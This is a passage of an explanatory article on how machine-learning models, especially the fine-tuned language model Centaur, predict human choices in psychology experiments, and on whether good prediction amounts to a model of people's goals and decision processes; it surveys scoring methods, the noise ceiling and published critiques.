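# Modelling human agency with machine learning: what counts as a model of a person's goals and strategies

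## Three questions a model of a person can answer

In psychology, economics and computer science, a model of a person is a rule or program that takes a description of a situation and returns what the person is likely to do in it. For a long time researchers wrote such models by hand, usually one for each kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles, but not how they learn or plan. With machine learning, a researcher instead collects a large record of what people did, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its forecasts fit the record. These models now forecast many human choices better than the hand-written ones do.

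It is less clear what such a forecast amounts to. People are agents, which is to say that they want things and go about getting them in one way or another, and a forecast can be right without touching on any of that. Three questions are easy to run together here:

1. What will this person do next?
2. What would they do if the situation changed?
3. What are they trying to achieve?

A model can answer the first very well and have no answer to the other two.

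### Maya at the café

Maya walks to the same café every weekday at eight. She may go out of habit, prompted by the hour and her front door, regardless of what she expects to find at the café. She may want coffee, or she may be meeting a friend who is always there at that time. All three explanations lead to the same prediction on an ordinary weekday, so observing her on more ordinary weekdays would not favour one over the others.

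Two interventions are enough to distinguish the accounts. An intervention is a deliberate change to a person's situation, made to see how their behaviour changes.

| What Maya knows at eight | Habit | Wants coffee | Meeting a friend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing unusual | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| The coffee machine is broken | Goes | Goes elsewhere | Goes |
| The friend is away | Goes | Goes | Stays away |

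Maya has to know about the change. If nobody has told her that the machine is broken, she will turn up wanting coffee, and an observer will wrongly conclude that she acts out of habit. Psychologists have run into the same problem. In some experiments, they made a snack unattractive by having people eat their fill of it. Most participants kept pressing keys for it anyway, and the experimenters took this for habit. In a later version, *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students to press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money, and then announced on screen that one of the two would now cost them money. A statistical clustering separated 71 students who clearly cut back on the costly item from 36 who changed much less. The 36 also rated the costly item as less unpleasant than the other students did, which suggests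 that some of them had not fully taken in the announcement. The correlation between how well it registered and how much behaviour changed was modest (0.32, where 1 would be perfect), so misunderstanding probably does not explain everyone who kept pressing.

Suppose Maya does know, and keeps coming through both changes. She may then be acting out of habit. In a well-known study, people who often ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it when it was stale, while people who seldom ate it there stopped. The natural reading is that the regulars were acting on habit, but De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, points out that they may have had a different goal, because an evening at the cinema may feel incomplete to them without popcorn, fresh or not. Maya might likewise come for the walk, or for the seat by the window. One can always invent another goal,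 but De Houwer accepts that if further tests turn up no support for it, one should conclude that the behaviour is habitual.

Most people also don't fit just one of the three accounts. The trial *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength* describes human habit, in contrast to that of rats, as an interplay of habitual and goal-directed processes. A real Maya may go mostly because she wants coffee and partly out of habit, because it is eight o'clock.

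### The basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives the action a person takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. Maya's policy covers ordinary weekdays and also mornings when the machine is broken, even if that has never happened, so watching her for a year reveals only part of it.

A *reward function* is a numerical score for outcomes or actions, which researchers use to represent what a person is after. For the Maya who wants coffee, it might give 1 to any morning with coffee in it and 0 to the rest. The *planner* is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including every bias and limit. If Maya forgets to read her messages, or overestimates how far away the next café is, those failings belong to her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation as

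p(R) = π

where the planner p takes in the reward function R and gives out the policy π. The coffee-seeker and the friend-seeker can share a planner (do whatever scores highest, given what you know) and differ only in R. Pure habit looks different in this notation: it is a planner that gives out the same walk whatever R one puts in.

The notation also shows that the table relies on an assumption about p. We assume that Maya acts sensibly on what she knows, so when she goes elsewhere on the morning the machine is broken, we conclude that she wanted coffee. Without some such assumption, even someone who knows the whole policy cannot answer the third question, because behaviour alone does not fix a person's goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

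A *goal* is a state of affairs that a person's behaviour is organised to bring about, such as having coffee or sitting with a friend. A *strategy* is the procedure a person uses to choose actions that pursue a goal. Two people with the same goal can have different strategies. One person who wants coffee walks to the usual café and, if the machine is broken, tries the next one. Another looks up which cafés are open and picks the nearest. If the usual café is the nearest, their behaviour looks the same on ordinary mornings.

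That leaves two kinds of model. A *predictive model* is fitted to forecast behaviour, without any claim about how the behaviour is produced. A tally of Maya's past mornings is one example. A *process model* has parts that are meant to correspond to steps or states in the person's decision-making. *A framework for building cognitive process models* (Jarecki, Tan and Jenny, 2020) also requires the intermediate steps to yield testable predictions of their own. Suppose that in one model, Maya checks her phone for word from the friend before setting out. We could refute that model with her phone's log even if it always forecast correctly where she goes. Prospect theory does not meet the requirement, because it gives a formula for the value of a gamble but does not specify the order of the mental steps involved.

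Researchers disagree about which cognitive models are process models. When Jarecki and colleagues asked 62 researchers about 116 models, agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0.60 counts as good.

### How a model learns from choices

To train a model on a record of choices, a researcher shows it each situation a person faced, and the model assigns a probability to each option. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the option the person took more probable. A large enough model could memorise the record, so researchers keep back some of the behaviour, the *held-out data*, and use it only to test predictions.

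The usual score is the *negative log-likelihood*: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person did. Its unit is the nat. For a single choice:

−ln(0.8) = 0.22 nats (the model gave probability 0.8 to the option the person took)

−ln(0.5) = 0.69 nats (the model gave it probability 0.5)

A lower log loss is better, and researchers normally report the average over all held-out choices. With two options, a model that always gives each a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 nats. Confident mistakes increase the loss much more. A model that gave a probability of 0.05 to the option the person chose scores 3.00 nats on that choice.

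Suppose we score two models of Maya on 200 held-out mornings. The habit model always gives probability 0.95 to her going to the café. The coffee model does the same on ordinary mornings, but gives 0.05 when she knows the machine is broken. This happens on one of the 200 mornings, and she goes elsewhere. On the other 199 she goes to the café, and each model has a loss of 0.05 nats. On the morning when the machine is broken, the coffee model's loss is again 0.05, while the habit model's is 3.00. The average losses are 0.051 for the coffee model and 0.066 for the habit model. Only the coffee model correctly predicts what Maya would do without coffee, yet its average loss is only about 0.015 nats lower. If the held-out data had included no such morning, the two scores would have been identical. A good score is therefore evidence that a model answers the second question correctly only to the extent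 that the held-out data contain the kind of change being asked about.

Many recent models of human behaviour began as language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word (strictly, each word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, a stage called pre-training (explained in CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*). *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset. To predict people's choices, researchers write out psychology experiments as text, with the instructions, the options and what each participant did, and fine-tune a language model on these transcripts. Where the next word in a transcript is the participant's choice, the model's probability for each word is its probability for that choice, so the score above applies unchanged.

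Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, were early to fine-tune language models on data from psychology experiments, and their models beat traditional cognitive models in two areas of decision-making. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used the same method on a far larger scale to build Centaur. They counted errors only on the words that record a human response and held out a tenth of the participants for testing. The method does not specify what a participant wanted. A fine-tuned model might still come to represent goals if that helped it to predict responses, but the training does not require it to.

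### Who needs more than a forecast

The owner of Maya's café, deciding how much milk to order for Tuesday, needs an answer only to the first question. Many other uses of such a model also require only that answer.

Scientists mostly want more than accurate prediction. *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* treats explanation and prediction as separate dimensions. The first is how far a piece of research identifies causal effects, and the second is how seriously it tests its predictions of outcomes. Research can score high on either and low on the other. People who build models of behaviour accept this distinction. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built a model from established principles of memory and learning, and they call a good fit to human choices necessary but not sufficient for a model of cognition.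 They also ran the model as a simulated participant to see whether it reproduced the effects from the original experiments.

The third question matters most to designers of assistants that act on a person's behalf. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that restocks according to what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos, so he or she keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry orders larger bags, then more of them, and the owner eats them all. The pantry forecasts the owner's eating successfully but fails as a guide to what the owner wants, and more records of eating would not fix this. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the missing piece is an understanding of how mental states turn into behaviour. In the terms used above, the pantry's designers have a policy but no planner. An assistant that had learned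 only "café at eight" would have the same problem with Maya. It might order her a coffee she does not want, or send her out to meet a friend who is in another city.

The reward function is also useful in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann note that engineers often prefer learning it to copying the policy when a system has to outperform the human or work in an environment where nobody has recorded the human's behaviour. In a city Maya has never visited, an assistant can act on knowing that she wants coffee, but not on knowing that she goes to a particular café.

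People who simulate a population to test a policy are asking the second question about many people at once. In *Why Do We Need Travel Behavior Theory in the Age of AI?*, Hawkins and Armantalab (2026) warn transport planners that models with similar predictive performance can rest on quite different assumptions about motivation and constraint, and so predict different responses to a change in policy. If the café's owner considers removing the coffee machine, models that matched last year's attendance equally well can give different estimates of how many customers would leave.

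Medicine is an unusually clear case because a clinical trial measures the effect of a change directly, by comparing a treated group with an untreated one. A simulator can forecast the response rate in one group by learning the usual response rates for that disease, without learning anything about the drug. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) therefore tests simulators on the difference between the groups, using 7,207 registered trials. Simulators trained on trial registries had no skill at predicting the difference, but a frontier language model that read the trial's protocol had modest skill.

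*From Plausible to Causal* (2026) proposes that a simulator of online communities is good enough if its outcome rates are close to the real ones for the particular interventions and outcomes of interest. Otherwise, its results hold only inside the simulation. This standard would also work outside online communities, but it is hard to meet because it requires real results for comparison, and people often run simulations because they lack real results.

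Off-the-shelf language models standing in for experimental subjects often get the direction of an effect right but badly exaggerate its size. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trace this to simulated people who are too much alike. The standard measure of an effect, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual answers, so too small a spread inflates the result. Across 25 effects from eight studies, frontier language models missed the human value of *d* by an average of 1.25 to 3.90. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large. Chiron, the model that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned partly on virtual respondents constructed to match published averages and spreads, missed by 0.22. That is much better, but the error is still as big as what psychologists call a small effect, and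 many policies that people want to test have effects no larger.

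## How accurately learned models predict human choices

### Choices between gambles

Theories of how people choose between gambles go back almost 300 years, so gambling is a good place to see what machine learning adds. In a typical problem, a participant chooses between $40 for certain and a 60% chance of $80, and a theory predicts the probability that people pick the first option. Until 2019, the largest dataset used to test such theories had fewer than 300 problems, and general-purpose learning programs did poorly with so few examples.

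*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced a much larger dataset, choices13k, of 242,879 online choices on 13,006 problems. Each participant was paid $0.75 for 20 problems, plus a tenth of their winnings on one randomly chosen problem. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on 9,831 problems, keeping about 1,000 for testing. A neural network is a program whose many adjustable numbers, called parameters, let it approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs.

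Peterson and colleagues built a series of networks with fewer and fewer restrictions, because an unrestricted network might predict well without anyone knowing why. The first had to follow expected utility theory, which multiplies the subjective worth of each payoff by its probability and adds the results. It could learn only how much each payoff is worth. The next could also learn how heavily people weigh each probability, as in prospect theory. The last had no restrictions.

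| Model | Problems where it picked the majority's choice |
| --- | --- |
| Expected utility, with learned payoff values | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, with learned payoff values and probability weights | 82.33% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories (described below) | 84.15% |

The team also tried a model with flexibility between that of prospect theory and the unrestricted network. It could combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, but had to value each gamble on its own. Removing that requirement brought the largest improvement in the series. How much people value a gamble evidently depends on the alternative, mostly on its payoffs. None of the 21 existing theories the team tested outperformed prospect theory on these data, even though several allow for context in some way.

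The team then used the network to look for a simpler model. Their mixture of theories has two curves for how much payoffs are worth and two for how much weight probabilities get, and small networks set the blend for each problem. One payoff curve gives losses more weight than equal gains, as in prospect theory. The mixture predicts almost as well as the unrestricted network and is much easier to interpret.

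The models differ by only 3.4 percentage points, though, in how often they predict the majority's choice. Expected utility theory with a well-chosen utility curve does so in four problems out of five. An automated search for short formulas, reported in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), found a version of prospect theory that reaches 82.4%, matching the neural version. The hand-written theories were still more accurate when the data was limited to the amount available in earlier experiments. Researchers have since trained networks on two-player games, but each of these models handles only one kind of task.

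### How Centaur was built and tested

The fine-tuned language model Centaur was meant to cover many kinds of task. Binz and colleagues first turned 160 experiments into text by hand. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including any feedback they received.

The language model was Llama 3.1, made by Meta, with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues left all of these unchanged and trained a small addition called an adapter. Each layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers W. The adapter adds a correction:

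Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here Y is the layer's output, α sets the strength of the correction, and L₁ and L₂ are narrow tables whose width, called the rank, was 8. If W is 8,000 by 8,000, it holds 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together hold 128,000. All the adapters together were 0.15% of Llama's size, and training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

The team then compared Centaur with 14 hand-built models, each applied to the experiments it was suited to. On held-out participants, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats, against 0.56 for the hand-built models and 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning. A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of about 0.64 for the choice the person actually made, and 0.56 to about 0.57. The lead varied a great deal by task, as these losses from the preprint, *Centaur* (2024), illustrate:

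| Task | Centaur | Llama | Hand-built model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing between gambles (choices13k) | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Choosing between money sooner and money later | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Remembering strings of digits | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Picking the odd one out of three objects | 0.81 | 1.14 | 0.83 |
| Choosing repeatedly between two uncertain options (horizon task) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

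In the published paper, Centaur is ahead in all but one experiment. In the preprint, it trails in two experiments, the horizon task and, very slightly, a test of grammar judgements.

The comparison favours Centaur in one respect, because Centaur receives everything the participant has done so far in the session and can use it to predict the next choice. Each hand-built model had a single set of parameters for all participants, so it could not adjust to a cautious or careless person.

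Binz and colleagues also had Centaur take part in experiments, feeding its own choices back in as the history. A model can predict people's next choices well and still drift into behaviour unlike a person's when it sees only its own earlier choices. In the horizon task, Centaur earned about as much as people did (an average of 54.1 against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree.

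### Experiments outside the training data

Held-out participants still do familiar experiments. To see whether Centaur could handle anything else, Binz and colleagues changed the experiments in three ways.

The smallest change was to the cover story of the two-step task, in which a participant makes one choice that leads to a second, and the second may bring a reward. Psych-101 contains versions in which spaceships fly to planets in search of treasure. In the test, magic carpets replaced the spaceships, and Centaur's loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the hand-built model and 0.63 for Llama.

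The next test changed the structure of the task. Psych-101 includes tasks in which people choose repeatedly between uncertain options, such as the horizon task, but these have either two options or more than three. On a three-option task called Maggie's farm, Centaur scored 0.42 and Llama 0.62. The hand-built model, with parameters fitted to the two-option horizon task, scored 0.98, not far from the 1.10 that equal guessing among three options would give. This is a good result for Centaur, though three options is only a small change for a model trained on tasks with both fewer and more.

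The third test used questions based on the American law school admission test, which involve logical reasoning, a area the team had deliberately kept out of Psych-101. Centaur's loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92, with no hand-built model to compare. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but Centaur's predictions still weren't good. It typically assigned a probability of only about 0.19 to the response a person gave.

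Other researchers have since tested Centaur on tasks even further from its training data. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, used nine published studies in which people did tasks such as working out what a piece of code would print or rating its readability. Centaur's predictions matched the spread of human responses more closely than Llama's did, which is some evidence that fine-tuning on psychology experiments teaches a model more than the quirks of those experiments.

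### The noise ceiling

No model should be expected to score zero. Suppose 100 people face the same gamble and 70 of them take it. A model that knows only the gamble can do no better than to give a probability of 0.7 to taking it, and its average loss is then

−0.7 ln(0.7) − 0.3 ln(0.3) = 0.61 nats

Guessing 0.5 every time would give 0.69. An improvement of 0.08 looks feeble, but there is nothing more to gain from the gamble alone. This limit is the *noise ceiling*: the best prediction score attainable on a dataset, given that people do not always repeat their own choices or agree with one another. (It is a ceiling on accuracy, and so a floor on loss.)

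One way to estimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy is to present the same item several times and measure how consistent the responses are. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) describes this method for brain recordings, and it works the same way for choices. Another way is to measure how well people's responses predict each other's. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) averaged all participants' rankings of how alike pairs of faces looked, and measured how well the average predicted each person's ranking. This gives an upper bound, because the average includes that person's own ranking. The study then repeated the calculation with that person left out of the average, which gives a lower bound. The true ceiling should lie between the two.

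Both methods need people to face the same situation. In most of Psych-101 they don't, because what a participant sees on trial 50 depends on what they did on the first 49. Binz and colleagues could therefore estimate a ceiling for only two experiments, choices13k and one on choosing between money sooner and money later. Centaur did better than the ceiling in both.

In the example above, the 70 people who took the gamble may be generally bold and the other 30 cautious. A model that has seen their earlier choices can tell them apart and beat 0.61. When the team withheld the earlier choices, Centaur reached only about half of the estimated ceiling, no better than the hand-built models. Its lead on these two tasks therefore came from the participant's history, which the hand-built models ignored. This may not hold for learning tasks, where the hand-built models also use the history. Critics also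 argue that Centaur relies on shortcuts in the sequence of choices, which would cast doubt on whether it models decisions at all.

### How large a model has to be

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, asked whether Centaur needed its 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned fourteen models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same transcripts. On familiar experiments, size hardly mattered. Fine-tuning a model with 0.6 billion parameters lowered its loss from 0.731 to 0.528, while moving from that model to one with 14 billion gained only another 0.019. (These are averages over 38 tasks, so they are not comparable with the 0.44 above.)

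The model size needed to match Centaur depended on the adapter's rank. It took 8 billion parameters at rank 4 and 3 billion at rank 8, Centaur's own rank, while 0.6 billion were enough at rank 32 and above. Adding training data had diminishing returns. For the largest model, successive doublings of the training set cut the loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

Oh and Gobet take this bunching as a sign that the models are close to the noise ceiling, and suggest using them to estimate the ceiling where the usual methods fail. A psychologist could then see how much predictable behaviour a theory leaves unexplained. But the models could also bunch together because they were trained in the same way and miss the same patterns. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the training method may miss structure in the data, in which case the true ceiling is higher.

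Eight models whose scores differed by at most 0.028 nats on familiar tasks differed by as much as 0.244 nats on 18 experiments outside Psych-101, where the largest model in each family was clearly the best. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new ones. A small fine-tuned model is therefore enough to predict the choices of new participants in a known experiment, but in a new experiment it may predict less accurately than a larger model that wasn't trained on human choices.

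### Assistants predict people less well

Many people who simulate human subjects use a chatbot. Developers make chatbots by taking a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and training it further to follow instructions or reason correctly. This further training is called *post-training*. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects predictions of human behaviour. They assembled Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, with many of the responses coming from experiments that other researchers contributed.

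Across three families of open models, the post-trained version nearly always predicted people's choices less accurately than its base model. The average effect (Cohen's *d*) was 0.11 for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. These effects are small but growing. In successive generations of Qwen models, the gap for instruction-following was 0.02, 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16. Meanwhile, the base models kept getting better at predicting people's choices.

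Assistants are less accurate than base models at picking people's choices, so their problem is not just overconfidence, or giving too much probability to one answer. The gap was largest in reasoning and language tasks. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may pick up human biases and shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, models that reason better will often be worse at predicting people who make mistakes.

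Further training on human choices can improve a model's predictions. After a base model was trained this way to produce Centaur, it predicted people's choices better than before on Psych-201 tasks it had never seen (*d* = 0.28). Giving a model a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference to its predictions.

### What kind of behaviour the scores cover

A model trained on some participants can predict the choices of others well above chance in dozens of tasks, including memory and learning tasks as well as gambles. Much of what people do in the laboratory must therefore follow patterns that can be learned from other people's choices.

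The tasks cover a narrow range of human behaviour. They have to work as text, which excludes most of what people do with their bodies or in conversation. Most are also short; the two-step task, for example, takes an average participant about 20 minutes. The people in Psych-101 are disproportionately Western and educated, although Psych-201 adds more children and more countries. Researchers cannot follow a participant from one experiment to another in either dataset. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) is an attempt to fill that gap, with a model trained to predict a person's behaviour in one experiment from their behaviour in a different one.

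The experimenter usually supplies the goal, which matters more for questions about agency. The instructions tell participants to find treasure, remember the digits or put the shape in the right category, and most participants comply. A model can predict their choices well by learning how people pursue the goal they were given, including the mistakes they make. In some experiments, such as those offering a choice between money now and money later, participants have to consult their own preferences. Maya gets no instructions before she leaves for the café, so a model of her mornings would have to predict her choices without the stated goal that most of these experiments provide.

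## Whether a good predictor is a model of how people decide

Centaur predicts people's choices in dozens of tasks, usually better than the models psychologists built for each task by hand. It is tempting to conclude that it must work something like a person. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Centaur predicts human choices accurately across many different tasks.
2. Only a system that shares the structure of human decision-making could do that.
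3. So Centaur shares that structure, and is a model of how people decide.

According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Pirolli and colleagues, 2025), the preprint by Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, a claim they tempered on publication. The published paper describes a model that predicts a wide range of behaviour as a first step towards a unified theory, and leaves the theory itself to future work. It still calls Centaur a foundation model of human cognition, and most of the criticism is aimed at that stronger claim.

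The first premise is roughly true, at least for laboratory tasks that can be presented as text. The second cannot be right as stated, because different procedures can produce the same choices. Maya's two ways of finding coffee led her to the same café whenever her usual one was also the nearest. In principle, a huge table listing a response for every possible history would predict as well as any model. It is safer to claim only that shared structure becomes more likely as the tasks become more varied, since a trick that works in one task will probably fail in another.

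That is reasonable, but it supports Centaur less than the number of tasks suggests. Centaur was trained on data from other participants in the same experiments, so it could have learned separate regularities in each one. New experiments are better evidence, and Centaur did well on those that differed only slightly from the training experiments, but much less well on logical reasoning.

### Predicting choices without the task

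People's choices are often predictable from their own earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the left key nine times out of ten will probably press it again, whatever the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested how far Centaur relies on such patterns by separating the task from the participant's past choices. In some experiments, Centaur outperformed hand-built models even without being given the task. In others, it did worse than those models when the past choices were removed.

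*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) uses the four tasks on which Centaur predicts people best. In one, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden, pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. Liu and Ding altered the transcripts in three ways and compared Centaur's predictions with those of the hand-built models.

| What Centaur received | Tasks where it beat the hand-built model |
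| --- | --- |
| The record of trials, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The record of trials, with an instruction always to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the keys the participant had pressed | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding argue that if Centaur followed instructions, it would have predicted J every time in the second condition and scored very poorly. They conclude that it does not understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

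The second condition does not really show whether Centaur follows instructions. The transcript still contains a participant who plainly disregards the instruction, planting some trees and rejecting others, and anyone asked to predict that participant's next keypress would disregard it too. A test would have to let Centaur make the choices itself.

The third condition is harder to explain away. The transcripts no longer mention trees, gardens or points, yet on two tasks Centaur predicted better from the sequence of keys alone than a model designed for the task. This is partly because the hand-built models were evidently easy to beat. Centaur also predicted better from the full transcripts than from any of the altered ones, so it makes some use of what Liu and Ding removed.

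### Masking what participants saw

Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut explanation on many more tasks, using eight small Centaur-style models of their own instead of Centaur. They removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments in stages. First they removed the instructions. Then they replaced what participants saw, and the feedback they got, with vague placeholders such as "some points" or "a shape", but kept the layout of each trial and a bare statement of the available keys. In the last stage, they left only that statement and the past choices.

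They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each stage:

R = (ln k − L_altered) / (ln k − L_full)

Here k is the number of options, ln k is the loss from giving every option the same probability, and the two L's are the model's losses on the altered and the full transcript. With two options, guessing gives a loss of 0.69 nats. If removing something from the transcript raises the model's loss from 0.49 to 0.59, then R = 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, which means the model has lost half its advantage over guessing.

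| Transcript | Average R |
| --- | --- |
| Full | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Content of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found, but masking the content eliminated it. (Oh and Gobet's main figure, that masking destroys 75.7% of what the models learned, is this step's share of the total fall from 1.00 to −0.26.) So on average, neither past choices nor the layout of the transcript explains these models' accuracy. Xie and Zhu's earlier result holds on the two sequential tasks where they found it, but those tasks are not typical.

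A model that merely lacked information could score zero by giving every option the same probability. A negative score requires confident wrong predictions, probably because a transcript full of placeholders is unlike anything in the model's training data. Some of the fall in score may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Training a new model on masked transcripts would separate the two effects.

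A further test avoids this problem by shuffling the earlier trials, which leaves their content intact. In one task, people pick the odd one out of three objects. Each trial is independent, so the order of past trials should not matter, and shuffling them barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another task, people choose between money now and money later. The experimenters had set each offer according to the participant's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. A model that only continued a run of key presses should have been sensitive to order in both tasks.

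Oh and Gobet accept that their models exploit statistical regularities, but argue that these are mostly regularities of the task. This is a good answer to the objection that such models leave out what participants see. It does not support the second premise, and Oh and Gobet do not claim that it does. In their view, the models specify no mechanism and so are not theories of cognition.

### Memory without human limits

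A system can use the same information as a person in a way no person could. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition. Bowers gave two examples in the *Science* news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). In a short-term memory test, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly recall about seven. In a reaction-time test, his team could prompt it to respond in one millisecond.

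The reaction time is the weaker example. A text model does not press a key, so a time of one millisecond is presumably just a number it generated.

The memory result matters more. Centaur had predicted people's answers in a digit-recall task far better than a hand-built model did, so it had learned something about how people perform on strings of ordinary length. But it had not acquired the limit that makes longer strings hard for them. The whole string is in the text it receives, and it can copy from any part of it, so it doesn't explain why people give up at around seven digits.

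Bowers and colleagues also complain that nobody severely tested Centaur, so it is unclear whether it reproduces many of the effects that psychologists use to choose between theories. An average score over millions of choices does not show whether it does, because an effect may appear in only a small fraction of them.

### Predicting one choice and producing a whole session

Nearly all the scores so far come from next-choice prediction, in which the model predicts each choice from the person's history up to that point. If a prediction is wrong, the model still starts the next trial from what the person actually did, so its mistakes do not build up. In unaided simulation, the model makes every choice itself and gets feedback on those choices.

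*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple rule to illustrate the difference between predicting choices and modelling how people make them. The rule repeats the last choice with a fixed probability. Suppose a person plays two slot machines, one of which pays out more often until the machines swap payout rates halfway through, and the person repeats their previous choice on 90% of trials. A rule that always assigns probability 0.9 to a repeat has an average loss of 0.33 nats, less than half the 0.69 from guessing. When the same rule makes its own choices, it switches machines on about one trial in ten whether it is winning or losing, so the swap has no effect on its behaviour.

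Binz and colleagues agree that unaided simulation is the stronger test, and they ran Centaur this way in two tasks besides the horizon task. In the two-step task, some people plan ahead, using what they know about which spaceship usually reaches which planet. Others repeat whatever was rewarded last time, and some mix the two. Repeated runs of Centaur produced a similar spread of strategies. In the other task, which was to predict other players' moves, Centaur was right 64% of the time about humans but only 35% of the time about an artificial agent. The people in the original study also found the artificial agent harder to predict.

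Namazova and colleagues got worse results in a slot-machine task with a swap after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it switched less convincingly, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it had to predict came from a simulated learner rather than people, which weakens the comparison, although people do normally switch within several trials.

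The two teams also disagree about the horizon task, in which participants see a few results from two machines and then get either one free choice or six. People with six choices are more willing to try the machine they know less about, because they can still use what they find out. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored about as much as people do. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining choices did not affect Centaur the way it affects people.

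*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026), a set of 24 psychological tasks for testing AI models, provides some support for the second finding. People chose the less familiar machine 10 percentage points more often when they had six choices left, while the predictions of the eight models tested moved by between −0.5 and 2.6 points. Minitaur, a smaller relative of Centaur trained on the same kind of data, missed most of the effect even when given people's real histories. But its average loss on this task was 0.409, close to the 0.400 of a simple learning model fitted to people. The comparison included only six participants, so the numbers are rough. Still, a model can evidently get a very good average score while missing the effect the task was designed to measure.

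Hou also used a card-sorting test, in which the player matches cards by colour, shape or number and has to work out the current rule from feedback, and the rule changes without warning.

| | Correct when playing unaided | Loss when predicting people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal guessing among four cards | 25.0% | 1.386 |
| Nox | 32.1% | 1.552 |
| Minitaur | 28.2% | 1.344 |
| Model designed for this task | 48.9% | 0.840 |
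| People | 50.0% | – |

Nox is a small language model whose developers trained it to return a decision in one step, without writing anything out. It played best of the seven open models, yet it predicted people's choices worse than giving every option the same probability would. This contrast is only weak evidence, because all seven models played close to chance, and Minitaur came first on both measures when Hou had every model take its most probable option.

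Both models predict people much less well than the model designed for the task, which has only four adjustable numbers. Namazova and colleagues found that the specialised model also predicted people better than Centaur itself, whose training data do not include card sorting. When Centaur played unaided, it made far more errors than people do, both by sticking with a rule that had stopped working and by abandoning one that still worked.

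### Functional and structural models

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, state the general objection to the second premise. A *functional* model reproduces what a system does, while a *structural* model also reproduces how the system does it, at some chosen level of detail. An aeroplane is a functional model of a bird, but studying its engines would not explain how birds fly. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like workings from human-like behaviour. They treat the distinction between functional and structural models as a matter of degree, since a perfect structural copy of a person would be another person.

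They then graded Centaur on the two-step task, using four requirements from research on how people do it.

| Requirement | Weight | Does Centaur meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updates its estimates of value after each reward | 1/3 | No |
| Values a first choice by where it is likely to lead | 1/3 | No |
| Keeps information between the choice and the reward | 1/6 | Yes |
| Has a memory of limited capacity | 1/6 | No |

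The second requirement is a calculation:

Q(a) = Σ T(a, s) V(s)

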